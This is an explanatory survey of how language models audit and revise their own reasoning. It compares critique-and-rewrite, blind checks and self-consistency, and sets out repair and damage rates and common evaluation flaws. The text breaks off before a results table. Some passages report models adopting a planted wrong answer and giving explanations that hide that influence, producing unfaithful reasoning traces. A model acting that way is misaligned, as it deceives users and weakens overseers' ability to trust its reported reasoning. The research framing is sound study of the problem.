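# Asking language models to audit their own reasoning: the procedures compared

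## What a reasoning audit is and which procedures exist

A reasoning audit is a stated procedure for inspecting a language model's answer and the working it wrote beforehand, and for acting on what the inspection finds. A language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Many current models write out their working before giving an answer, which improves the answer on many kinds of problem, but the working can still contain mistakes. Since the working is in something close to ordinary language, the obvious remedy is to check it by reading it, and the cheapest way to do that is to use the model that wrote it.

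Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* why a model that can correct its answer didn't give the correct one to begin with. Part of the explanation is that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, use the example of Boolean satisfiability, where the task is to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Finding the values can take an enormous search, while checking a proposed set only requires reading through the formula. It is much less clear how many everyday questions are easier to check than to answer.

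### The running example

A customer asks a model what an item costs after a shop raises its price of 80 by 25 per cent and then cuts the new price by 25 per cent. The customer also writes below the question that the answer is 80. The model writes that "the changes cancel" and answers 80.

The right answer is 75. The rise adds 20 and takes the price to 100, and the cut then removes a quarter of that, which is 25. The example is invented, and it is easy enough that a strong current model would be unlikely to get it wrong. It is useful because it has two separate problems. The reasoning contains a false step that anyone can find by checking the arithmetic, and the question comes with a suggestion that may have determined the answer or had no effect on it.

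### What counts as an audit, and who does it

A model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text it writes on the way to its answer. In the example, the trace is the single remark about cancelling. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) limits the term to the unfiltered text that comes before the solution. An explanation produced afterwards or a cleaned-up summary is a different document, and auditing it is not the same as auditing the trace. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, hid its trace and sometimes gave users a summary, whereas DeepSeek's R1 printed the whole trace, which often ran to pages for simple problems.

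Kambhampati and colleagues also object to the name "reasoning trace". It suggests steps like those a person might take, and they argue that this creates false confidence, because the usual training rewards correct final answers and doesn't guarantee anything about the text before them. They prefer "derivational trace". The warning is fair, but "reasoning trace" is established, and one can use it without believing anything about what the text reveals.

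A self-audit is a reasoning audit in which the model that gave the answer is also the auditor. Intrinsic self-correction is a narrower term, which Huang and colleagues use for a model that revises its answer using only its own abilities, without a tool, outside evidence, another model or a correct answer to compare with. A model that checks its answer of 80 with a calculator is auditing itself, but any correction it makes is not intrinsic. A model that reports a doubt but keeps the 80 has audited itself without correcting its answer. Stav and colleagues keep the same strict definition in 2026 because an improvement obtained with outside feedback does not show that a model can find its own mistakes.

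Many audits come from outside the model. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) lists tools that verify an output or take over error-prone computation, separate models trained as critics, reward models that return a score instead of a comment, and debates among several instances of a model. A person can also check the reasoning by hand. A calculator can check a claim about three quarters of 100, but it can't assess a legal argument.

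The line between a model auditing itself and being audited by something else is less clear than the definitions suggest. In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) have a separate model grade the traces of five models, but their default grader, GPT-4o, is also one of the five. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for these methods, sorts them into intrinsic, external and fine-tuned, but lists Reflexion as both intrinsic and external. It is often more useful to ask what new information an audit adds than who performs it. A calculator adds reliable arithmetic, for example, while a second reading by the same model may add nothing new.

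### Four steps, and where procedures differ

Nearly all the procedures follow the same steps. The model answers, an auditor inspects the answer and perhaps the trace and reports what it finds, and someone or something then keeps, changes or withdraws the answer based on the report. In the price example, the model answers 80, the auditor checks the step "the changes cancel" and reports that the cut applies to 100, not 80, and the model changes its answer to 75. A common prompt sequence, which Huang and colleagues took from earlier work, has three requests: answer, review the answer and produce feedback, and answer again in light of the feedback. Stav and colleagues use a similar sequence for complex reasoning problems and, for their other tasks, a shorter one that combines review and revision in a single request.

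Procedures differ in what the auditor sees. It may see the question, the note, the trace and the answer, or it may see the question without the first answer or without the note. A blind check is one made without seeing the first answer, or without seeing a detail that could bias the check. Chang and Geng also call their protocol blind, but they mean that the auditor isn't given the correct answer. Their auditor still reads the trace, so it would see "the changes cancel".

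The question put to the auditor varies just as much. In one of their prompts, Huang and colleagues ask the model to review its answer and report any serious problems, without specifying what kinds to look for. Chang and Geng's auditor scores whether the conclusion follows from the steps, whether evidence supports the claims, whether the trace covers alternatives, and whether the reasoning is of the right kind for a question about causes. In *Verify Before You Commit*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) supply a list of six faults, including missing assumptions, circular reasoning and contradiction. The list also includes unjustified inference, which is presumably how "the changes cancel" would be classified. Other prompts concern how sure the model is, or what influenced its answer, rather than the quality of the argument.

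After the audit, the model itself often decides whether the criticism warrants a change. Yuan and colleagues' system is designed for agents (models that take actions, such as calling tools). It repeats the audit and the repair until no fault on the list remains, and the agent acts only after that. *ContextGuard* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the model sort its draft into requirements met, facts confirmed, possible omissions and possible errors. The instructions let the model revise only the possible omissions and errors. If the rewrite differs too much from the draft in structure or length, a rule discards it and restores the draft.

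Some early experiments used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising, and this made a large difference to the scores. GPT-3.5 first got 75.9 per cent of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, right. When Huang and colleagues used the key to stop the revision as soon as an answer was correct, the score rose to 84.3 per cent. When the model had to decide for itself, the score after two rounds was 74.7 per cent. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the design is flawed for any model, because someone who already has the answer key does not need the audit.

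### The families of procedures

A few procedures depart from the usual order. *Audit-of-Understanding* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues, 2025) has the model list the premises a solution needs and audit them before it answers. In the price example, a bad premise would be that both percentages refer to the same amount, which the question does not support. The paper formally defines a "reasoning trace" as the set of premises the answer cannot do without, rather than as a text. Models trained to check their work can run the whole cycle inside a single trace. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that several reasoning models, after an error of their own, most often begin their next text with a marker such as "Wait". In self-consistency, one asks the same question several times independently and keeps the most frequent answer, without inspecting the reasoning.

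| Family | What happens | Nearest older practice |
|---|---|---|
| Critique and rewrite | The model criticises its answer, then rewrites it in the light of the criticism | Editing |
| Blind checks | The auditor works without the first answer or without the biasing detail | Independent replication |
| Fixed lists of premises and faults | The auditor goes through premises or steps and looks for named faults | Argument analysis and audit practice |
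| Reports on influences and confidence | The model states what swayed its answer, or how likely the answer is to be right | Psychology of judgement |
| Trained-in checking | Training builds checking and correction into the way the model answers | None outside machine learning |
| Self-consistency | The model makes several independent attempts and the most frequent answer wins | Statistics |

Some method names come up often in this literature. Self-Refine is a form of critique and rewrite that repeats a cycle of feedback and revision. Chain-of-Verification replaces the free-form critique with verification questions that the model writes and then answers. It counts as a blind check only if the model answers them without seeing the draft. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) gives SCoRe and S²R as examples of trained-in correction. SCoRe uses reinforcement learning, which rewards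 the model for good outcomes during training, to teach revision over several turns.

The analogies in the last column are loose. An editor usually hasn't written the manuscript, and two laboratories that run the same experiment are more independent of each other than two runs of one model. Self-consistency is on the list because it is the baseline that any audit has to beat, since the extra text an audit requires could be used for more attempts instead. But if the customer's note leads most of the attempts to answer 80, the vote returns 80. Yuan and colleagues object that attempts sharing a hidden assumption will agree with one another, and that their agreement is no evidence that the assumption holds.

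### The argument and the cause

Judging whether the argument for 80 is any good requires quite different evidence from finding out what made the model answer 80, though the two questions sound alike.

Checking the argument takes only its text and some arithmetic. A percentage rise followed by an equal percentage cut does not restore the original amount, because the cut applies to a larger amount than the rise did. The model, another model or the shopkeeper can work this out without knowing where the argument came from or looking inside the model.

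The cause is harder to determine. The model may have taken 80 from the note and written "the changes cancel" to make the answer look justified. Or the note may have played no part, and the model made the common mistake of thinking that equal percentage changes undo each other. The trace would be the same in both cases. If the model now reports that the note influenced it, the report deserves trust only if it is connected to the process that produced the answer, which requires the model to have some access to its own inner workings. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose that a self-report (a model's statement about itself) is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. Accuracy alone is not enough. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large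 Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture. "The note influenced me" could also be correct without introspection, since anyone who read the conversation would suspect the note.

A good argument can also hide the real source of an answer. Suppose the note had given 75 and the model had written out the correct derivation. An audit of the argument would rightly pass it, even though the note might have determined the answer in advance. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates soundness, which is whether the steps meet the standards of correct reasoning, from causal dependence, which is whether the conclusion depends on those steps. Its example is a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm and a planted line that wrongly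 gives their sum as 32. A model may copy that line into otherwise proper working and answer 32 without mentioning where the figure came from.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace or explanation states what produced the answer. A faithful trace can contain a bad argument. If the model went wrong because it assumed that the changes cancel, a trace containing the step "the changes cancel" is faithful. Barez and colleagues therefore say that soundness is not strictly required, although they also list it among the properties they consider jointly necessary. Yuan and colleagues instead call a step faithful when the question, the earlier steps and the available evidence support it. Under their definition, "the changes cancel" is unfaithful even if that assumption produced the answer.

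An outsider can investigate the cause without relying on the model's own account. The simplest way is to delete the note and ask the question again many times. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, instead insert a flawed passage into the reasoning trace and check whether the model's later reasoning or its answer changes. They separately test whether the output is consistent from reasoning to answer, with no unexplained reversal, because a text can be coherent without having produced the answer. A model that simply replies to the question "why 80?" generates more text without running any such experiment.

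*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studied a set-up very similar to the customer's note. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In three small models, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When then asked to explain their choices, three of the four models tested attributed them to the expert in at most 1.8 per cent of items, and the fourth did so in 6.4 per cent. A model produces the explanation in a separate computation that starts from the answer already given, and this computation may not use whatever caused the answer. It still might, since an explanation could draw on the expert's verdict without naming it, and Eftekharizadeh leaves that possibility open.

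Researchers disagree about whether models have any such access. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the record of that behaviour. It also describes one in which models' stated judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. Psychologists had a similar dispute about people decades earlier. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts that Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often lack access to the processes behind their judgements and explain them using general beliefs about how such decisions are made. Smith and Miller replied a year later that the evidence compared individual reports with effects measured across groups, so it could not establish what any particular person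 had access to. The same difficulty applies to the price. Even if the note pushes the answer towards 80 on average across a thousand runs, it may not have done so in the run where the model wrote that the changes cancel.

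## How to tell whether an audit helped

Finding out whether an audit improved an answer is much easier than finding out what caused the answer. An evaluator takes questions with known answers and marks the model's answer to each one before and after the audit. Each question then has one of four outcomes, shown here for the price problem, where the right answer is 75.

| | Right after the audit | Wrong after the audit |
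|---|---|---|
| **Wrong before** | Repaired: 80 becomes 75 | Still wrong: 80 stays, or becomes 85 |
| **Right before** | Still right: 75 stays | Damaged: 75 becomes 80 |

Comparing accuracy before and after an audit shows only the difference between the number of answers the audit corrected and the number it made wrong. A rise of 2 percentage points could mean that the audit corrected 2 answers in every 100 and damaged none, or that it corrected 12 and made 10 right answers wrong.

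Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, works out what one can infer from published totals about how many answers a review repaired and damaged. In one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 school maths problems correctly before reviewing its answers and 183 afterwards, so the review damaged eight more answers than it repaired. Only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so the review could have repaired anywhere from none to all nine of them, and damaged between eight and 17 correct ones.

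### Gain and break-even

Let a be the share of first answers that are right. The repair rate r is the share of wrong first answers that the audit turns into right ones, and the damage rate d is the share of right first answers that it turns into wrong ones. The audit adds r of the wrong answers, which make up 1 − a of the total, and loses d of the right ones:

gain = (1 − a)r − ad

The gain is zero when r − ar = ad, which gives the break-even accuracy:

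a = r / (r + d)

An audit raises accuracy only when the model's starting accuracy is below a break-even point, which depends on the share of wrong answers the audit repairs (r) and the share of right answers it damages (d). Suppose r is 30 per cent and d is 5 per cent. If a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, the audit repairs 60 of the 200 errors and damages 40 of the 800 right answers, so accuracy rises by 2 points. If the model starts with 900 right, the audit repairs 30 answers and damages 45, so accuracy falls by 1.5 points. The break-even accuracy is r/(r + d), which here is 30/35, or about 86 per cent.

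The requirement is much harder to meet when first accuracy is high. Reitich points out that r must be more than three times d at a first accuracy of 75 per cent, and more than 19 times d at 95 per cent. At 95 per cent, an audit that damages more than about one in 19 right answers lowers accuracy even if it repairs every error.

Repeating the audit doesn't solve this problem. If both rates stay the same from round to round, accuracy moves towards r/(r + d), whether it starts above or below that value. The model at 80 per cent rises to 82, then 83.3, and never passes 86, while the model at 90 per cent falls towards the same figure. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) also treats the rates as constant and derives a ceiling on accuracy. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar plateau in experiments, where a model might fix one mistake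 in the first round and make another in the third.

### Why strong models need not lose

If r and d were fixed, every improvement in a model's first answers would make the audit less worthwhile, and eventually harmful. But the rates depend on the model. Stav and colleagues report how often each of the four outcomes occurred, as shares of all questions, and one can calculate the rates from those. These are the results for the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a benchmark of hard reasoning problems, in per cent:

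| Model | First accuracy | r | d | Break-even | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 27.8 | 11.8 | 35.1 | 25.1 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0 | 19.6 | 37.9 | 34.1 | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.0 | 11.5 | 8.3 | 57.9 | +3.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 42.0 | 26.7 | 23.2 | 53.5 | +5.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84.0 | 25.0 | 3.5 | 87.8 | +1.1 |

The two weakest models lose a little and the strongest gains a little, because the strongest model's damage rate is about a tenth of theirs. Only the DeepSeek and Flash Lite gains are statistically significant, so whether the other three gained or lost could be due to chance. The difference in damage rates is much larger.

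The damage an audit does also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 damaged none of its right answers on Boolean satisfiability, where checking is easy, but 77 per cent of them on the multiple-choice questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. It got only 11 per cent of those questions right at first, and many of these right answers were presumably guesses.

The wording of the request also affects the repair and damage rates. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 8B three kinds of prompt and averaged the results over three benchmarks. Asking the question again gave a repair rate of 29 per cent and a damage rate of 9 per cent. A prompt that encouraged confidence lowered these to 15 and 4 per cent, and one that encouraged criticism raised them to 49 and 32 per cent. The model is old, but the trade-off is a general risk, because a prompt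 that makes a model more likely to change its answers can also lead it to change correct ones.

Extra material in the prompt can have the same effect. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when the prompt contained only the task and its own program, and 100 when the prompt also included material written by another model. Values of r and d measured in one set-up are therefore a poor guide to their values in another.

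r may also fall as models improve, because the errors that remain are the hard ones. Li (2026) proposes this in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*. DeepSeek-Chat, which was right 94 per cent of the time, repaired 17 per cent of its errors, while the weaker GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku repaired 27 and 29 per cent. The idea is reasonable, but this is weak evidence for it. DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors and repaired five, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 35 per cent, a range that includes the rates of both weaker models.

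### Detecting, locating and correcting

An audit can fail to detect an error, to locate it, or to correct it. In the price problem, the auditor detects the error if it marks 80 as wrong, locates it if it identifies "the changes cancel" as the faulty step, and corrects it if it arrives at 75. An auditor could detect and locate the error but still give a wrong answer, such as 85.

Detection needs two measures, recall (the share of wrong answers that the auditor flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of right answers that it flags). Recall alone is not enough, because an auditor that flags every answer has perfect recall. Location is usually measured by how often the auditor names the first wrong step. Correction can be measured by the share of detected errors that the model then fixes.

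Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, connect these measures to the gain for systems that revise an answer only when it is flagged. In such a system, r is recall multiplied by the share of flagged errors that the model fixes, and d is the false-alarm rate multiplied by the share of flagged right answers that it spoils. The invented rates above could come from an auditor that flags 60 per cent of errors and 10 per cent of right answers, with a model that fixes half of the flagged errors and spoils half of the flagged right answers. Catching more errors or fixing more of those caught would raise r, but the two may require different changes.

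Multiplying the share of errors a model detects by the share of those it fixes gives its total repair rate only if the model leaves unflagged answers alone. In Li's experiment, Claude 3 Haiku recognised 15 of its 148 wrong solutions as wrong, yet repaired 43 when a separate prompt asked it to check and correct them. It seems to have solved some problems again from scratch without noticing a mistake. GPT-3.5 recognised 82 per cent of its errors, but Li tested only wrong solutions, so the experiment doesn't show how often it would also flag correct ones.

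Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which models could correct errors once they were told where the errors were. Li instead gave each model its own guess at the location as a hint, which lowered the repair rate from 27 to 15 per cent for GPT-3.5 and from 29 to 13 per cent for Claude 3 Haiku. Li says that the hints hurt all three models, but the paper's figures show DeepSeek-Chat going from five repairs to eight. The results are compatible with the earlier work, because a model that guesses the wrong location may then try to fix a step that was correct.

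Researchers have disagreed about which stage limits audits. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the work up to May 2024 and concluded that the bottleneck was producing reliable feedback, since models could usually improve an answer once they had it. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) found the opposite problem in planning tasks. A model trained to mark wrong steps caught 99 per cent of them, and about 90 per cent of the steps it marked were in fact wrong, but it produced no more valid plans than before. Measuring only accuracy after the audit would not distinguish these two failures.

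### The same quantities under other names

Papers use many names for the repair and damage rates, and some divide by a different total. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026), a study of speech transcription, reports a "break-rate", the share of error-free drafts that a model spoils when correcting them. When correcting its own drafts without the audio, the model spoiled 13 to 32 per cent of the error-free ones, depending on the collection of recordings, compared with less than 3 per cent when it had the audio. *CyberCorrect* (2026) reports an "overshoot rate", the share of corrections that make the output worse.

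| Name | Used by | Meaning here |
|---|---|---|
| Critique Score | Yang and colleagues | r |
| Confidence Level | Yang and colleagues | 1 − d |
| Correction and corruption rates | Reitich | r and d |
| W2C and C2W | Stav and colleagues | (1 − a)r and ad, as shares of all questions |
| r and d | Chen and colleagues | The same rates, but only among answers that trigger a revision |
| Break-rate | *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* | d, counted over whole drafts |
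| Overshoot rate | *CyberCorrect* | Harmful corrections as a share of all corrections |

An audit can look much more or less harmful depending on the total used to calculate the rate. Stav and colleagues report Claude Haiku 4.5's 77 per cent damage rate on Humanity's Last Exam as 8.5 per cent because they divide by all the questions. In the invented example, the audit that damages 5 per cent of right answers has an overshoot rate of 40 per cent if the 60 repairs and 40 damaged answers are its only changes.

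### Faults that make audits look better

Kamoi and colleagues found that many positive results for self-correction came from unrealistic or unfair tests. They concluded that no major study had shown models correcting themselves through prompting alone on general tasks, except where checking is unusually easy. For example, a model listing politicians born in New York can check each name separately.

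The most serious fault is using the answer key to decide when to stop, as some early experiments did. This prevents the audit from changing right answers, so d is zero and the gain cannot be negative. Testing only wrong answers, as Li did, has a similar effect. Claude 3 Haiku repaired 61 per cent of its errors in up to three rounds of reflection, but a user who doesn't know which answers are wrong would have to run the same process on the right ones too.

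A weak first prompt lowers *a* and leaves easy errors for the audit to repair. Kamoi and colleagues found that Self-Refine's first prompts sometimes contained examples with the wrong labels, while its correction prompts described the task properly. The equivalent in the price problem would be telling only the auditor that the second percentage applies to the new price. If the auditor can search the web, the model should also be able to search before it first answers. Otherwise, the comparison partly measures the value of searching.

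An audit also uses more tokens than a single answer. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) gives an example in which one chain of thought takes 300 tokens and three rounds of self-criticism take 1,600. The fair comparison is therefore with self-consistency using the same number of tokens, because the extra tokens alone could explain an improvement over a single answer.

Mirzaei generates 16 independent answers to each question and repeatedly draws smaller groups from them, which gives the accuracy of the vote for each number of answers from one to 16. An audit is worthwhile only if it does better than a vote that uses the same number of tokens. The audit's total includes the critiques and verdicts that the user never sees. Counting calls to the model is cruder, because a one-word verdict and a long rewrite count the same. Even Mirzaei's count leaves out the text that the model reads,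 which can be considerable when each round includes all the earlier ones.

Many reported gains are also too small to distinguish from chance with the number of questions used. Mirzaei estimates that with 100 questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a difference in accuracy extends 3 to 8 points either side when both methods answer the same questions, and further when they answer different ones. Suppose an audit gains 2 points on 100 questions by correcting six wrong answers and spoiling four right ones. That could easily be chance. At the same rates, 1,000 questions would give 60 corrected and 40 spoiled, which is borderline by the usual standard. Trying several methods and reporting the best makes a lucky result more likely, so Mirzaei corrects for the number of comparisons.

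When a question has no answer key, researchers often have another model judge whether the audit helped, but the order of the answers can affect its choice. Reitich had Qwen 2.5 choose among four candidate answers to each of 200 maths problems, and it chose the first one listed 79 per cent of the time. After Reitich shuffled the answers, it still chose the first one 68 per cent of the time, although that was now usually a different answer. A single judge that favours the second of two answers, or the longer one, could rate an audited answer higher even when it is no better.

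Chen and colleagues identify a fault that the survey did not cover. Automatic graders look for a final answer and mark the question wrong if they can't find one. Suppose the model correctly works out 75 but runs out of space before stating it, then states it after the audit. The grader records a repair, although the reasoning was already right. Chen and colleagues separated these cases from real changes of answer in tests of several small and medium-sized models. Changing the prompt could turn an apparent loss into an apparent gain on the same models and tasks, while the effect of real changes stayed small. Two much larger models showed apparent gains of up to 27.5 points with no net gain from changed answers, though this part of the study was small.

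Some evaluations since the survey are better. Stav and colleagues withhold the answer key, report all four outcomes and test for significance, but they don't compare with self-consistency. Mirzaei makes that comparison with proper intervals, but only on mathematics and on models of at most 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* includes a simple chain-of-thought baseline and finds it competitive in accuracy and efficiency.

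### A checklist for a claimed benefit

- How many right answers did the audit damage, and how many wrong ones did it repair?
- Is the first accuracy of the model you want to use above or below r/(r + d), with rates measured on similar questions?
- Did anything in the procedure depend on knowing the correct answer?
- Did the first attempt have the same instructions and tools as the audit?
- Does the audit beat self-consistency at the same number of tokens?
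- Does the confidence interval for the gain exclude zero?
- Who or what marked the answers, and how did it treat those it couldn't read?

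## Critique and rewrite

Critique and rewrite is the most direct kind of self-audit. Self-Refine and Reflexion, both from 2023, are well-known forms of it. A 2025 proposal shortens the critique to a single follow-up question.

### Self-Refine

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses three prompts to have one model write an answer, give feedback on it, and improve the answer using that feedback. The feedback and rewriting steps then repeat. Each rewriting prompt includes all the earlier answers and feedback, so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake.

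The feedback prompt contains examples of the criticism the model should write. Good feedback is specific (it identifies the words or lines at fault) and actionable (it proposes a change). If a program adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time, the feedback should point to the slow loop and suggest the formula N(N + 1)/2. The cycle stops after a set number of rounds, or earlier if the feedback contains a stop signal, such as a score. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds.

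"Self-Refine" reports an average improvement of about 20 percentage points over seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Most of the tasks involved writing or programming, where a first answer can be acceptable and still leave room for improvement. In dialogue, for example, GPT-4's refined replies won 74.6 per cent of comparisons with its first ones. On school maths problems, the three models gained 0, 0.2 and 0.2 points respectively.

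The maths result arose because ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94 per cent of its answers, although about 25 per cent of all the answers were wrong. Even if it criticised only wrong answers, it approved at least three quarters of its errors. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

Madaan and colleagues also tested whether the content of the feedback matters. When ChatGPT rewrote a text to express the opposite sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with general feedback and 0 with none. The effect was much smaller when it revised programs to make them faster. Its score rose from 23.9 to 27.5 with specific feedback, but it reached 24.8 by revising without feedback, so part of the gain came from trying again.

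### Reflexion without outside feedback

*Reflexion* (Shinn et al., 2023) divides the work among an actor, an evaluator and a self-reflection model. The actor attempts the task and the evaluator scores the attempt. After a failure, the self-reflection model writes a short note about what went wrong and what to do differently. The actor then starts again with the note in its memory, which usually holds at most three notes. The process ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt.

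Shinn and colleagues claim gains of 22 points on household tasks in a text-based simulation, 20 points on HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles) and 11 points on a Python programming test. But the evaluator often used information that the model did not have. On HotpotQA, it compared each answer with the correct one. In the household simulation, the best results came from a hand-written rule that triggered reflection when the agent kept repeating an action or took more than 30 actions. The programming version ran the code against tests that the model had written, which provided information that rereading the code would not.

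Without outside feedback, the model has to evaluate its own answers, and if it accepts a wrong one, it never reflects on it. Huang and colleagues tried Reflexion's prompts on 100 HotpotQA questions with and without the answer key. GPT-4 answered 49 correctly at first. With the key it reached 59, but without it the score was still 49 after one round and fell to 43 after two. GPT-3.5 went from 26 to 29 with the key and to 25 without it. The samples are small, but neither model improved without the key.

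### "Could you be wrong?"

*Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) proposes asking a model the title question after it has answered. The idea comes from research on human judgement, where asking people why they might be mistaken can improve their decisions. A model may likewise have relevant information that it left out of its first answer.

Hills demonstrates the prompt on three cases with ChatGPT-4o, each repeated more than ten times. In one, the model had to assign words to "Sara" or "John". It gave the family words to Sara and the career words to John, and after the follow-up it pointed out that it had followed gender stereotypes. In another, it answered a multiple-choice question about a disease of an invented organ, then noted that the disease appeared to be fictional. In the third, it described the "too much choice" effect in psychology and mentioned the failed replications only when asked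 whether it could be wrong.

Hills claims that the question brings out biases, counter-evidence and alternatives missing from the first reply, but does not measure accuracy. The prompt doesn't ask for a new answer, so a user who wants one has to request it. Hills gives no fixed stopping rule, but suggests repeating the question until the model offers no further criticisms, or asking it to explain all the ways it could be wrong.

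All three demonstrations start from an answer with an obvious fault or omission, so they can't show how often the question would lead a model to abandon a good answer. "Yes, I could be wrong" is true of almost any answer, so only the reasons that follow it can be informative.

### One repair and one confirmation

Suppose the model has answered 80 to the price problem and then receives Self-Refine's feedback prompt. In a successful run, it writes that "the changes cancel" is wrong because the cut applies to the raised price, not to 80, and that it should subtract a quarter of 100. This feedback is specific and actionable. The model changes its answer to 75, finds no errors in the next round, and stops.

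In an unsuccessful run, the model responds to the same request for feedback by writing that a 25 per cent rise and a 25 per cent cut cancel out, that 80 also matches the customer's figure, and that everything looks good. It stops after one round. The customer is arguably worse off than before, because the wrong answer now appears to have been checked, although the feedback only repeated the original mistake.

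Reflexion has the same two possible outcomes. If the model rejects 80, it writes itself a note to calculate the price after each change, then solves the problem again. If it accepts 80, it writes no note and makes no second attempt. Asked "could you be wrong?", the model might find that it took both percentages of the same amount, or it might say that the shop could round its prices or add tax, without addressing the arithmetic.

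The good and bad runs both end with the model approving its answer, so the customer can't use that approval to tell them apart unless the model is more likely to approve right answers than wrong ones.

### The dispute of 2023 and 2024

The early dispute centred on whether models can make that distinction. Huang and colleagues tested four models without an answer key. Revision did not improve any model's accuracy on maths or common-sense questions, and sometimes reduced it sharply. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent after one round on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Llama 2 fell from 62 to 36.5 per cent after two rounds on school maths. Huang and colleagues suggest that wrong options on CommonSenseQA often seem somewhat relevant, so asking a model to look for problems can push it towards one of them.

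The losses depended on the model and the wording. When the feedback prompt was "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation", GPT-4 Turbo's score on each test fell by only half a percentage point (one question in 200) after two rounds.

Huang and colleagues also reran a task on which Self-Refine had succeeded, writing a sentence that contains 20 to 30 given concepts. With the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53 to 61.1. When the first prompt gave fuller instructions, the model scored 81.8 without revision, and revising with Self-Refine's prompts lowered the score to 75.1. The original gain seems to have come from instructions that the first prompt should have included.

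In reply, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) argue in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* that the earlier prompts encouraged models to change their answers. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 correctly chose "field" when asked where you can find a snake in tall grass. After a prompt to "find problems" with that answer, it noted that snakes also live in forests and switched to "tropical forest". When asked neutrally to verify whether the response was the most appropriate answer, it kept "field".

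They compared three sets of prompts at zero temperature. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token, and at zero the model always picks the likeliest one. These are the average accuracies over several benchmarks, in per cent:

| Model | First answer | After "find problems" | After "correct or incorrect" | After neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8 | 69.1 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
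| GPT-4 | 89.1 | 80.5 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2 | 56.0 | 55.8 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 | 62.1 | 71.8 | 74.8 |

Neutral prompts raised average accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points, and Liu and colleagues report that all four gains are statistically significant. But the neutral wording also avoided much larger losses, over 11 points for Llama, and this seems to be its main benefit.

The evidence for zero temperature is weaker. Higher temperatures reduced the benefit for GPT-3.5 but made little difference to GPT-4. Huang and colleagues had already used zero temperature for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, and by default told those models that the answer could be correct or incorrect, but accuracy still fell. Liu and colleagues consider that prompt biased too, so the disagreement is mostly about wording.

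Liu and colleagues also found that revision works better when the model gives its reasons before its verdict. On CommonSenseQA, verdict-first revision gave GPT-3.5 the equivalent of one more correct answer out of 1,221, and reasons-first revision gave it seven more. When the first prompt hadn't asked for reasoning, reasons-first revision raised accuracy from 75.35 to 75.92 per cent. GPT-3.5 scored the same 75.92 per cent when the first prompt did ask for reasoning, so the revision only made up for a weak first prompt.

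By the end of 2024, it was reasonable to conclude that asking a model to find faults was risky and that asking it neutrally did little to improve accuracy. But the models in this dispute are now old, and most of the tests were school maths or multiple-choice questions.

### Which tasks benefit

In June 2026, Stav and colleagues asked instead which kinds of task benefit from revision. They expected it to help where a model can easily check an answer, where a problem needs a lot of reasoning, and in word games, where a model may find a better move on a second look. They ran all their tests at zero temperature, with one revision.

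The experiments on Boolean satisfiability (SAT) and the word games used the two-step protocol, with review and revision in a single prompt. Those on BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam used the three-step protocol, with a separate critique. The SAT review prompt told the model to check every clause of the formula in turn. The BBEH critique prompt told the model not to assume the answer was right or wrong, and to report an error only if it could identify a specific mistake.

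The table gives results before and after revision. The first three columns of results show the percentage of correct answers, and a dagger marks a statistically significant gain.

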